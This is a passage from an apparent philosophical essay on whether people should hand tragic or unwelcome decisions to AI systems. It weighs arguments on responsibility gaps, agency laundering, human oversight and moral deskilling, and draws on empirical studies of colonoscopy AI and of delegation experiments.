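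Danaher agrees that public institutions should use lotteries in many such cases, and adds that computers can help to run large ones. But he thinks other decisions should be based on reasons. A health service dividing money among hospitals and technologies has to weigh many considerations that differ in importance, and a lottery would ignore those differences. A machine could take account of far more considerations than a person can.

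This reply works for health budgets but does not cover many of the cases his argument seemed to fit best. In a WIRED article, reposted in The Broodle's *The case for outsourcing morality to AI*, he describes tragic choices as ones between "morally equal or close-to-equally-weighted actions". A lottery is well suited to such choices. If the two patients have equal claims to the ventilator, flipping a coin spares the physician the decision as much as a program would, and both families can understand how it works.

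Danaher could answer that two claims may be hard to compare without being equal. Even a small advantage should break a tie, but a physician who learned that one patient would live a few months longer than expected might still be torn. Tossing a coin would ignore the extra months, which perhaps should count. A program has to give them some weight, but nobody knows how much. One could use reasons to rule out the clearly weaker claims and then draw lots among the rest.

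Lotteries also have problems. Filler and Brown (2005), in *Casting Lots*, point out that a lottery masks the important decisions that officials make before the draw. They also object that lots ignore need and merit. Boyle (2008), in *Choices both tragic and gay*, quotes the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, who wrote that the arbitrariness of a lottery makes losers "feel helpless and depersonalized", but he notes that they gave no evidence for this. If a program denied a patient the ventilator, he might feel just as helpless, and he would find it harder to check the program's fairness than a lottery's.

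Judges have a similar problem when rights conflict and they are still unsure how to decide after considering law and justice. *Second-Order Decisions in Rights Conflicts* discusses a proposal by Charles Barzun and Michael Gilbert that judges should then use a second-order decision procedure, a rule for deciding cases that ordinary reasons can't settle. Such a rule could spare a judge an impossible comparison, and it needn't involve a machine.

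A machine's advantage over a lottery is therefore greatest in large allocations with many considerations of unequal weight. The burden of choice is probably lighter in these cases, because officials who set a budget or a speed limit rarely meet the people who will die as a result. A physician at the bedside carries a heavier burden, but she can often decide by lottery and doesn't need a machine.

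### Does the person who delegates stay responsible?

Somebody still has to decide to use the machine, and the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci concludes that delegating a task does not reduce one's responsibility for what follows. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) examines the fear that technologies meant to improve our control will take it away from us. In an example Danaher adapts from Di Nucci, hospital managers who have to divide money among treatments for different illnesses let a machine do it, and something goes wrong. They would have been responsible if they had divided the money themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that.

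Danaher grants that people can hold the managers responsible for delegating, but he denies that the managers must be responsible for everything that follows. He argues that a moral distance separates the decision to delegate from the decision the delegate makes. The farmers may be right to go to an arbitrator even if she divides the field badly, and they use her to separate their decision from hers. He also thinks that people who understand how tragic a choice was should be slower to blame those who delegated it. In his last reply he goes further and says that perhaps nobody should be responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice, whether or not it is delegated.

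The arbitrator is an awkward example for Danaher. The farmers agreed to let her decide, and she can explain her decision and answer for it, whereas the patients may never have agreed to the program, which cannot answer for anything. The example shows that people can blamelessly hand over a decision when responsibility passes to another person, but not that responsibility may disappear.

The suggestion that nobody should be responsible also calls into question the need for a machine. If the physician deserves no blame for a careful choice between two patients, people could stop blaming her when she makes it herself. Danaher answers that people are used to blaming and feeling guilty, and that machines "could be the disruptive force" that breaks the habit. That is a prediction about human behavior, so it needs evidence.

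The two sides may also mean different things by responsibility. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon distinguish theories in which facts about control and knowledge determine who is responsible from theories in which our practices of praise and blame do. Di Nucci's example appeals to what the managers did, which a change in attitudes cannot alter. Danaher hopes to change the practice of blaming, but if practices don't determine who is responsible, people could stop blaming managers who were responsible.

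Taking advice from an AI may not relieve people of blame. For *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine*, Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,653 people in Germany about a cancer screening in which a physician took advice from either an AI system or a colleague. Respondents rated each party's moral responsibility for the diagnosis from 0 to 6. The physician's average rating was slightly higher with the AI than with the colleague (5.22 against 5.02), and the hospital management's was also higher (3.10 against 2.70).

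When the diagnosis was wrong, the ratings of all the people involved added up to 13.70 with the AI and 15.77 with the colleague. But the AI had replaced one of those people, and including its own rating raised the total to 15.56. Respondents held the AI partly responsible without holding the physician less responsible. The physician still made the final diagnosis, so the result might be different for a program that decides alone. The survey gives little support to the hope that using a machine will stop people from blaming the doctor.

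Di Nucci seems right that the managers must answer for choosing the machine and for how it divides money, but Danaher also seems right that they may not deserve blame for every bad result. Both can be right because having to explain a decision is different from being at fault for it. A European Commission report that Danaher cites distinguishes an accountability gap, in which nobody gives a public account of a harm, from a culpability gap, in which nobody is to blame. It lists failure to compensate the victims as another gap. Accepting a gap in blame would provide most of the relief Danaher wants, and he gives no good reason for leaving the families without an explanation.

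### Agency laundering

If people may sometimes disown a choice, others will disown choices they should answer for. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with hiding the source of illegal money. On their definition, a person launders her agency when she meets five conditions:

1. She is morally responsible for some matter.
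2. She makes sure that another person, body or process helps to cause the outcome.
3. She presents it as having morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. She thereby obscures how far she caused the outcome herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account properly for something that is her responsibility.

In the simplest example from Rubel and colleagues, which involves no computer, a university department chair wants to abolish phlogiston studies but does not want to face the anger of the phlogistologists. She picks a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish the subject, gives it the decision, and tells anyone who complains that the decision was the committee's. They contrast her with a chair who also expects the committee to abolish the subject but sets it up because she believes in democratic government. This second chair only has to explain why she delegated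 the decision, and she can do so honestly.

Companies can do the same with software. Rubel and colleagues discuss Uber, which predicts when fares will rise and uses this to get drivers onto the road. Its co-founder Travis Kalanick said, "The market is setting the price," although Uber had built the pricing system. The company also reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goals. Rubel and colleagues do not count these reminders as laundering, because Uber has openly said it uses them to keep people driving.

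Danaher's first reply is that laundering is wrong only if somebody ought to be responsible, and with tragic choices perhaps nobody should be. But the wrong that Rubel and colleagues describe is avoiding an explanation, and someone can do that even if the decision was good, as abolishing phlogiston studies may have been. Hospital managers who knew that their program nearly always favored younger patients, but told families it was neutral, would be laundering their agency even if every choice it made was truly tragic.

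He also admits that people will falsely call their choices tragic to escape responsibility. He wants them to ask openly, before they delegate, whether the choice is really tragic and whether the benefits are worth the loss of agency. This is a better reply, because it asks decision makers to behave like the democratic chair. But a manager who wants a program to choose whom to dismiss has a strong motive to conclude that the choice is tragic, so somebody who gains nothing from the answer should check it.

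Danaher suggests social insurance funds that would pay victims of unexpected harm without making any individual liable. That could work well as compensation, and it might be quicker than a lawsuit. But a family would not learn from the payment why the hospital had used the program, or whether anyone had noticed the problem before.

### Would a machine make the choice harder to ignore?

Danaher lastly considers the objection that algorithms make trade-offs more visible and therefore more painful. The example is COMPAS, a program that some US states used to predict whether defendants and prisoners would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. Researchers then showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all be met at once.

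An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 60 in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. A program labels some people high-risk. In both groups it labels 75% of those who will reoffend, and 75% of the people it labels do reoffend. In the first group it labels 60 people, 15 of them wrongly, which is 37.5% of the 40 who will not reoffend. In the second group it labels 20 people, 5 of them wrongly, which is 6.25% of the 80 who will not reoffend.

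The label is equally reliable in both groups, yet a harmless person in the first group is six times as likely to get it. Changing the cut-off for one group could narrow that difference, but the label would then mean different things in the two groups. Some researchers regard algorithms as a cure for self-deception because a programmer who has to choose the cut-off must notice this conflict, while a judge who relies on impressions can avoid noticing it.

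Danaher accepts that machines can have this effect. But he says designers can also build systems that combine many considerations without showing how much each one counts, much as a person does. He thinks this opacity, which most writers treat as a fault, can be a benefit in tragic choices, because people find it easier to leave a trade-off to the machine when they can't see it.

This is the weakest part of Danaher's case. He had said that people should delegate only if they are confident that the machine deals with the moral trade-offs, and it is hard to be confident without knowing how it makes them. If the ventilator program had learned from past decisions to give disabled patients a low priority, its opacity would spare the hospital discomfort by hiding this. Opacity would also make laundering easier. Relief that depends on not seeing the trade-off comes close to the illusionism that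 Danaher found least attractive.

One can defend a more limited kind of secrecy. The physician at the bedside may not need to know how close the two patients' scores were, since knowing might only torment her. The hospital could keep the scores from her while letting independent reviewers test the program and explain its priorities to the public and the families. But people would have chosen those priorities and would have to answer for them. The physician would have less to bear because other people had taken on some of the responsibility.

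Danaher admits that choosing between delegation and personal responsibility involves a "meta-tragedy", because either choice means giving something up. This limits the relief he can promise. By his own account, the hospital managers who install the program have made a tragic choice and can expect some regret about it.

### Is it bad to be responsible for a wrong?

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) think responsibility gaps can be valuable even when the choice is not tragic and nobody feels bad about it. In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, they imagine a government that must decide who qualifies for financial aid. Human officials and an AI system would make the same number and kinds of mistakes, and each mistake would deny somebody money he is due. If officials decide, it is a second bad thing, besides the applicant's loss, that a person is responsible for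 wronging him, whereas they assume nobody is responsible if the AI decides.

Some of this badness comes from consequences such as punishment, lost friends and a guilty conscience. Mainz and colleagues, following the philosopher Victor Tadros, argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is also bad in itself. They ask the reader to imagine a parent whose daughter, Anna, fought another girl, Dora. One girl attacked wrongfully and the other defended herself. Even if both girls died and nobody else would ever learn the truth, the parent should hope that Anna was not the attacker.

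The example is persuasive about Anna, but an attack is very different from a clerk's mistake. Mainz and colleagues suggest that officials who have poor information through no fault of their own could suffer more than they deserve by being responsible for wrongly refusing aid. But if they could not have known better, it is doubtful that they are responsible for wrongdoing at all. Careless or prejudiced officials would benefit more from having the decision taken away from them. One of the paper's examples is a pair of racist recruiters, one who enjoys rejecting black applicants and one who does it out of habit. A company should certainly stop them from deciding, but mainly for the sake of the applicants.

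Mainz and colleagues also consider the objection that machines would deprive people of the good of making right decisions. They reply that a wrong decision can matter more than a right one. If each right decision added 10 points and each wrong one subtracted 10, two right decisions would total 20, the same as three right ones and one wrong one. They think most people would prefer the two right decisions if the wrong one came from racial prejudice.

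That may be true of prejudice, but we still need a way to weigh ordinary mistakes. An official who gets 95 out of 100 applications right does 95 good things and 5 bad ones. Handing these decisions to a machine would improve her moral record only if each mistake counted more than 19 times as much as each correct decision. A few terrible mistakes might count that much, but a delayed payment probably would not.

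Another objection is that replacing doctors with machines to save them from doing wrong would be paternalistic. Mainz and colleagues answer that they have identified only one reason in favor of responsibility gaps, and that other reasons can outweigh it. They accept that practicing medicine skillfully may be valuable in itself, and that professional norms may depend on letting people make critical decisions, including wrong ones. A doctor who wants to keep making her hardest decisions presumably knows she will get some wrong, and she may see that risk as part of caring for her patients.

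## The objection that people should make some choices themselves

Moor wanted people to determine empirically which decisions computers may make, and Danaher asked whether delegating decisions would spare people suffering. A critic could accept every test result and claim about suffering and still object to a judge who let a program pass sentence, because she should have made that choice herself.

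This objection can rest on several grounds, each of which would rule out something different. A person who hands over a choice may be showing weakness. She may have a duty to supervise whoever decides for her, or the act may lose its point when somebody else performs it. She may owe her attention to the person whose life is at stake. And people who stop making moral choices may lose the ability to make them.

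### Avoidance as a failing

Immanuel Kant, in *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784), blamed laziness and cowardice for most people's dependence on others. He called this condition nonage, or being a minor, and defined it as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Kant thought people bring it on themselves when they have enough understanding but lack the courage to use it. His examples were relying on a book for understanding, a pastor for conscience, and a physician for a diet. "I have no need to think, if only I can pay," he wrote, since others will take care of "that disagreeable business".

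Kant also thought that the habit of letting others think for us reinforces itself. The guardians who do the thinking warn people that walking alone is dangerous. People would learn to walk after a few falls, but those who have never tried are frightened and lack practice.

For a painful choice, the argument requires three premises: the person is able to choose, she hands the choice over because she is afraid or can't be bothered, and adults who can think for themselves ought to do so. The argument seems to apply to the manager who has to dismiss 20 of her 100 employees. She knows the staff and the business, and she wants a program to pick the names because she dreads picking them.

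The best reply is that the objection condemns the manager's motive, and a motive is a poor guide to whether an act is wrong. Another manager might buy the same program because she has noticed that she always protects the people she eats lunch with. Kant's definition doesn't cover people who lack understanding, and she has realized that she lacks it. Wanting relief isn't always cowardice either. A physician who has chosen between patients thirty times in a month has shown courage, and may reasonably want somebody else to make the next choice.

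Kant left more room for delegation than his opening suggests. He distinguished the public use of reason, as when a scholar writes for readers, from its private use, as when someone carries out the duties of a post. An officer on duty must obey orders he thinks mistaken, but he may publish his criticisms. By that standard, a physician could follow her hospital's allocation program on the ward and criticize it in a medical journal. Kant did limit this obedience. He thought a pastor who found that his church's doctrines contradicted the heart of religion would have to resign.

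Kant also allowed a man to postpone his own enlightenment for a limited time, but not to give it up for good. He argued that a church council could not bind its successors to an unalterable creed, even by oath, because later generations must be free to correct it. So his objection applies mainly to delegation that nobody may question or undo. It also concerns only the character of the person who delegates, and doesn't explain why the employees on the manager's list should mind.

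### Keeping watch over whoever decides

Two centuries later, the philosopher Arthur Kuflik (1999) asked in *Computers in control* when it is rational to transfer authority to a computer and when it is an irresponsible surrender of one's autonomy. He concluded that people can reasonably defer to a person or machine with greater expertise, but cannot reasonably give up "background-oversight" responsibility. This means they must be prepared to review, at least periodically, whether the expert is doing what they authorised, and to take back the authority if not.

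Kuflik's reason is that fallible people design the machines. Computers can make up for poor memory, slowness and fatigue, but people cannot eliminate their own unreliability by building machines. He adds that people make this unreliability worse if they rely on programs so heavily that they lose touch with the human experience behind the design. Suppose a hospital bases its ventilator program on what physicians learned in one epidemic. If physicians no longer make such judgments, there may be nobody left to notice that the next disease behaves differently.

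Under this objection, people may delegate almost any decision as long as they keep checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Kuflik among writers who stress answerability, which a focus on legal liability alone leaves out. On this view, the hospital must be able to explain why it kept trusting the program.

People may not be able to do this checking well. Counting the faulty parts that a machine missed is easy, but where standards are fuzzy, people have to judge the machine's reasons, and they may be persuaded by them. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports an experiment with 18 moral dilemmas in which an AI's recommendations, when given with its reasoning, influenced people about as much as human social pressure did. Recommendations without an explanation had less influence. This isn't necessarily a fault, since people ought to be moved by good arguments. But Moor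 relied on a machine's reasons to reveal its competence, and a reviewer who is persuaded by the reasons for a bad decision will approve it.

Training may not be enough to prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained in using AI. Sánchez favors having clinicians form their own view before consulting the system. That is sensible for a diagnosis, but for a painful choice it would give physicians back the burden that the program was supposed to remove.

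Periodic review could avoid this. A hospital panel might take one in fifty past cases, decide each from the records without seeing the program's answer, and then compare the two decisions. Its members would have to think hard, but no patient's life would depend on their decisions. They would also need real power to withdraw the program. Susienka quotes Karen Yeung's warning in a Council of Europe study that human supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control.

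### Acts that lose their point

Kuflik also claims that some tasks are inappropriate to hand to anyone else, however reliable the substitute. His examples are choosing a gift for a friend and solving the daily crossword. A program might choose a scarf that the friend likes better, but part of the point of the gift is that the giver thought about her. Similarly, people do the crossword because they want to solve it, not because they need it completed.

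The objection assumes that some of an act's value lies in who does it and how. That is plausible, but it applies to few of the decisions people don't want to make. Both of Kuflik's examples are things people usually like doing, whereas a brake inspection serves its purpose no matter who does it. Even the manager's layoffs would save the same money if a program picked the names, so if her attention matters, it must be for the employees' sake.

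Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, extends the idea to some very unwelcome decisions. He draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is a choice between a secure job as an accountant and a satisfying one as a musician. Many people who thought neither job better would still be undecided if the accountant's pay rose by $500 a year, so the two jobs were not equally good.

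These choices have no right answer for a machine to discover. Kozlovski thinks the chooser has to commit herself to being someone who puts security before art, or art before security, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to choose one job. A program could pick a job for her, but she would then give up the power to shape who she is. On his account, high stakes alone don't make a choice unsuitable for delegation, since people already let computers trade stocks and drive cars. Personal choices can be delegated too, if they have a correct answer.

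If Kozlovski is right, Danaher recommended delegating the very choices that people should make themselves. The physician who is still torn after learning that one patient would live a few months longer is in the same position as the musician who hears about the $500. But the musician is choosing how to live her own life. A patient would have good reason to complain if his survival depended on what kind of doctor the physician wanted to be.

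Kozlovski says that societies face hard choices too, such as whether to favor the people who are worst off or those who would benefit most. Such social choices are a better model for allocating ventilators. The public could commit to one of these priorities, and a program could then apply it to each patient. This is close to what Moor's one prohibition required.

### Someone to bear the weight

Susienka argues that when an AI system makes decisions about prisoners or patients, they are denied recognition respect, even if the system reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Recognition respect is the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply because they are human moral agents.

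Susienka thinks this respect requires more of a judge or doctor than a correct decision. Someone must understand what the decision will mean for this particular person's life, endorse it and take responsibility for it. She calls this bearing the moral weight. She argues that an AI system cannot do this because it lacks self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. A judge who only reads out the system's conclusion doesn't do it either. Her argument applies most strongly where a relationship already creates duties, as between doctor and patient, and she mostly sets aside autonomous weapons and vehicles.

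The decider may also lose what Susienka, borrowing from the philosopher John Dewey, calls "effective responsibility", the sense that one's own participation helps to shape society. People who stop making society's gravest decisions may stop feeling that its actions are theirs, and may stop questioning its rules. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence on the defendant in front of her may come to doubt the law, while a program could apply the same law repeatedly without anybody having to ask whether it was just.

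Susienka also objects that statistical predictions treat a defendant as a member of a group, such as people in his zip code, when he deserves a judgment about his own case. This objection is less convincing, because a physician who tells a patient that he has six months to live is also reasoning from other people with the same disease, and a program might take more of the patient's circumstances into account than she does.

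A more serious problem is that Susienka assumes equal results, and so avoids saying how much accuracy is worth giving up for recognition. Suppose that 1,000 patients apply for an expensive treatment, and that doctors would wrongly refuse 30 of them and a program only 20. If doctors keep making the decisions, all 1,000 patients get a decision from someone who felt how serious it was, but ten more of them go without treatment they should have had. Those ten could reasonably say they would have preferred the treatment.

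Susienka accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall. She also would not stop people from having an AI judge if they want one, perhaps because human judges have treated them unfairly. It follows that if a defendant has a claim to a human decision, he can waive it, but a judge who finds sentencing painful cannot waive it for him.

Susienka's critics can also point out that the people whom machines would replace often bear no weight. An official who refuses forty benefit claims before lunch has not thought about what any of the refusals will mean. Susienka herself mentions weight spread so thinly through a community that nobody acknowledges carrying it. She could answer that the official is failing in a duty, and that he could do better with more time, while a program never could. That is a good reason to give him fewer files. But if the government refuses to do so, applicants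 will still not get recognition from him, and replacing him with a program removes only the chance that they might.

People also often hand painful decisions to courts and committees, and few would say that separating parents wrong their children by letting a court settle custody. So the person who first faces a choice need not always be the one who makes it. But as with the farmers' arbitrator in Danaher's example, the burden of deciding then passes to other people, who hear the case and put their names to the ruling.

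Susienka's argument may also allow machines to do much of the work. A doctor who studies a program's recommendation, agrees with it and explains it to her patient has endorsed the decision, even if she did not work it out herself. Susienka doubts that this compromise would last, because supervisors are under pressure to conform. That doubt is reasonable, but it is a reason to worry about doctors signing recommendations they have not read, which a hospital could address by giving doctors time and protecting those who disagree.

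Some evidence suggests that ordinary people make a similar distinction. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports a study of 302 people who considered either an AI that enforced moral rules or one that made moral decisions. Preference for the AI averaged 46.89 in the first group and 34.47 in the second. When explaining their answers, 52% of the decision-making group said that moral situations need humans because such situations are emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33% of the rule-enforcing group. These answers mostly concern whether a machine can handle the situation, so they don't establish that people feel they have a right to have someone bear the weight of the decision.

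### Moral skill and disuse

Green, in *artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice, and credits the idea to the philosopher Shannon Vallor. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) applied it to soldiers who work with autonomous weapons, and warned that the risk remains significant even when a human is "on the loop", supervising a system that acts by itself. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu (2026) similarly argues that soldiers normally acquire military virtues by repetition on the job, and he expects autonomous weapons to make them slacken until they lose those virtues.

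The *TWCF Project Description*, a research plan from the Australian National University, sets out the argument that automation may deprive people of the experience they need to develop moral judgment, because moral judgment is a kind of practical wisdom, which people develop only through experience. The plan describes this argument as controversial. Behaving well clearly takes practice, but people might learn to judge well purely intellectually. If so, a manager could maintain her judgment by studying and arguing about cases.

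Practice can also damage character. Soldiers may suffer lasting harm from killing, known as moral injury. *A Taste of Armageddon*, an article on autonomous weapons, treats this injury as a deterioration of character and asks whether armies would therefore be obliged to replace soldiers with machines. If killing can make soldiers' character worse, sparing them from it might protect the virtues that Vallor and Güneysu want to preserve. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* goes further and questions whether deskilling is a suitable concept for the problem.

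People who delegate narrow tasks may also have more attention left for harder judgments. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that they could lose technical skills but gain humanistic ones. It also warns that people may always hand over the same type of task first and so lose the skill it requires, and it finds no sure way to prevent this. This seems especially likely with unwanted decisions. A manager who delegates the decisions she most dislikes will still get practice at awarding bonuses but not at dismissing people.

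How much skill a person could lose by handing a choice to a computer depends on how often she makes it. A physician who allocates a last ventilator once in her career has no practised skill to protect. People who make such choices every week have that skill, and they also have the strongest claim to relief.

### Evidence from endoscopy

ANU's researchers wrote that the technology was too new and powerful to wait for a study that tracked moral skill over time. Research on other mental abilities is also thin. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 584 empirical papers. Only 21 dealt with recent AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The review also covered only harms, so it cannot show whether the overall effect is bad.

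Some of the best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a physician passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting adenomas in late 2021. The date of each colonoscopy then determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could see how physicians performed without it once they were used to it. The 19 physicians, who had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without it in the three months after.

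The drop has other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme during the study, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that a heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubted that such experienced physicians could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues noted that the centres with the best rates at the start fell furthest, which could be partly because chance had raised their starting rates. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

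In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The Polish study used a different measure, so the rates below can be compared only within each row.

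| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first phase and the last in either group. Six endoscopists did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same. The two studies may both be right, because the Polish physicians were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and any deskilling may fade once people have to work without it. But some of the inexperienced Norwegians did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect.

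Other results are also evidence against lasting harm. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the physicians may simply have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six endoscopists.

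Even a clear fall in detection would be only indirect evidence about moral skill. The software marked suspicious spots while the physician went on examining the patient, and the decline may have been in her attention to a screen. No test can confirm that a manager dismissed the right people in the way a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. Research on pilots is slightly closer to the moral case. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), automation leaves their manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to follow the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Still, pilots agree that the plane should land safely, while people facing a moral choice often disagree about the goal.

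Vallor's claim therefore remains plausible but largely untested. If it is true, it supports limiting delegation more than forbidding it, and Danaher already wanted people to keep enough choices to stay in practice. The Polish results suggest that staying in practice could be difficult, because the physicians' detection rate without AI fell even though they still did almost half of their colonoscopies without it.

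### Discomfort as a restraint

A related argument is that people harm others less because doing so feels bad, so they may do more harm if a machine removes that discomfort, even though their values haven't changed. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* describes a "moral buffer", a psychological distance that computer interfaces can create between people and the harm they do. The danger is greater when users see the interface as a legitimate authority.

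Discomfort can help in this way only if the person can choose to do no harm. An officer can hold his fire, and a manager who can't bear to dismiss 20 people may propose a pay cut instead. The physician with one ventilator has no such alternative, because a patient will die whatever she chooses. The argument is therefore much stronger against delegating attacks and dismissals than against Danaher's central example.

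Distress can also make people choose badly. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* warns that people are willingly giving up their judgment, which relies on imagination and empathy as well as reasoning. But people feel empathy more easily for someone in the next office than for someone far away. A distressed manager may dismiss the staff of a distant branch to spare the people she would have to tell in person, or she may put off the decision until the firm fails and everybody loses their job. A program that ignored whom she knows could correct the first mistake, but a deadline may be enough to prevent the second.

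### When a choice is one's own to make

On these arguments, three features count in favor of making a choice oneself. One is a role or relationship that creates a duty to the person affected, such as a judge's duty to a defendant or a friend's to a friend. The inspector owes drivers safe brakes, but he has no relationship with them that requires his personal attention, and a more accurate machine would serve them better. Roles also limit who may take over a choice. A judge who cannot face a case may be able to pass it to another judge, who will hear the defendant as she would have.

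The second feature is that the person affected is owed reasons. Someone who loses his job, his liberty or his treatment can fairly ask why, and he needs an answer from somebody who understands the decision and stands by it. This matters most where standards are unclear, because nobody can point to a record of correct results instead. A doctor can still use a program's recommendation, but she has to know enough about it to defend it to her patient.

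The third consideration is what a person gains by not deciding. The inspector gains relief from boredom, which Moor counted as a reason to use the machine. But if the manager wants to avoid facing the people she dismisses, her relief leaves them worse off. Wanting this also makes her a poor judge of whether the program is good enough. She can test her motive by asking whether she would still use the program if she had to tell each of the 20 people in person that she had done so, and why.

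None of these features is decisive alone. An exhausted physician has a close relationship with both patients and owes their families an explanation, but she can hand the choice to colleagues who will explain it to the families, and the patients lose nothing when she does. The manager's case has all three features. She could reasonably let a program check the employment records or warn her if she is favoring her friends, but she should choose the names and tell those people herself.

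## Experiments on when people hand over an unpleasant choice

The manager who dreads choosing 20 people to dismiss is invented, but psychologists and economists have put real people in milder versions of her position. They gave participants a choice, offered to let somebody or something else make it, and counted how many accepted. Some of these experiments offered only a human delegate, and their results suggest what people want from one.

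### Passing a choice to another person

In 2016 the marketing researcher Mary Steffel and her colleagues Elanor Williams and Jaclyn Perrmann-Graham published a series of experiments on choosing for others. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes one in which participants imagined choosing a hotel for a business trip, either for themselves or for their boss, and could let an office manager choose instead. They passed the choice on more often when the room was for the boss, especially if the options were unappealing two-star hotels rather than luxurious five-star ones. In decisions about business, hotels and meals, people were two or three times as likely to delegate an unappealing choice for somebody else as one for themselves.

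People hand over unpleasant choices for others partly because they fear blame. When all the hotels were poor, participants booking for their boss delegated more if the boss would know who had made the reservation. But even those whose boss would never find out delegated more than people booking for themselves. Steffel concluded that people also delegate because they expect to feel responsible for someone else's bad outcome, whether or not anyone blames them.

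Participants also cared who would take over. They were less willing to delegate if they would still be officially responsible, and they avoided passing choices to junior colleagues because they expected to get the blame anyway. According to the World Economic Forum's *With great power, comes great responsibility* (2016), people looked for a delegate with the authority to take responsibility for the consequences, even if that person knew nothing relevant to the decision.

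People can also avoid choosing by putting a decision off or flipping a coin. Steffel and her colleagues found that people were no more likely to use these methods when choosing for others than when choosing for themselves, and argued that neither method relieves the decider of responsibility and blame. This complicates the case for lotteries as an alternative to Danaher's machines, because a physician who tossed a coin might still feel responsible for the death. A lottery adopted as hospital policy might work better, since the hospital has the authority to take responsibility for it.

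Steffel and Williams (2017), in *Delegating Decisions*, studied choices people make for themselves. They distinguished disappointment, which people feel whenever things turn out badly, from regret, which they feel when they are at fault. Delegating doesn't guarantee a better outcome, so it offers little protection against disappointment, but it can protect against regret if some of the fault passes to the delegate.

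In a pilot study, 196 people imagined eating an ice cream they disliked. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their own responsibility at 5.91 if they had picked the flavor and at 4.52 if they had asked the server, Jenny, to pick it. Their rating of Jenny's responsibility rose from 1.69 to 3.27 when she picked. Delegating shifted some responsibility to her, but participants still held themselves more responsible.

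People delegated hard choices more often than easy ones. Steffel and Williams offered 366 students a free pair of earphones and let them leave the choice to the experimenter. When the options were earbuds and over-the-head headphones, 11% did so, compared with 28% when both were earbuds, one pair silver and the other grey. In an imagined medical case, 20% of students left a decision about neck surgery to their doctor when the information was in plain language, and 38% did when the same information was in medical jargon. In another experiment, people were no more likely to delegate a choice of doctor when it would bind them for a year than when they could change it freely.

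People were more likely to hand over a difficult choice to someone with relevant expertise, but many did so even when the other person had none. When people had to choose between two films they found similarly appealing, 79% let a friend choose if the friend had seen both, and 54% did so even if the friend had seen neither. When the films were easier to choose between, only 30% left the choice to a friend who had seen neither.

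The evidence about regret is weaker than these results. Steffel and Williams asked 823 people how they would feel about choosing a bad flavor of ice cream. Of the two emotions measured, only regret had a direct statistical link to delegating. They estimated that between 0.003 and 0.04 of the effect of difficulty came through regret alone, and between 0.18 and 0.41 through the feeling of difficulty without either emotion. People may therefore have delegated hard choices mostly for reasons that the questions about regret did not measure, such as not wanting to make the effort.

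Bad options alone did not make people more willing to delegate choices that affected only themselves. In the earlier hotel experiments, bad options did make people more willing to delegate when the boss would have to stay in the room. The manager and the physician are also choosing for somebody else, who will suffer from what they choose.

### What this predicts for machines

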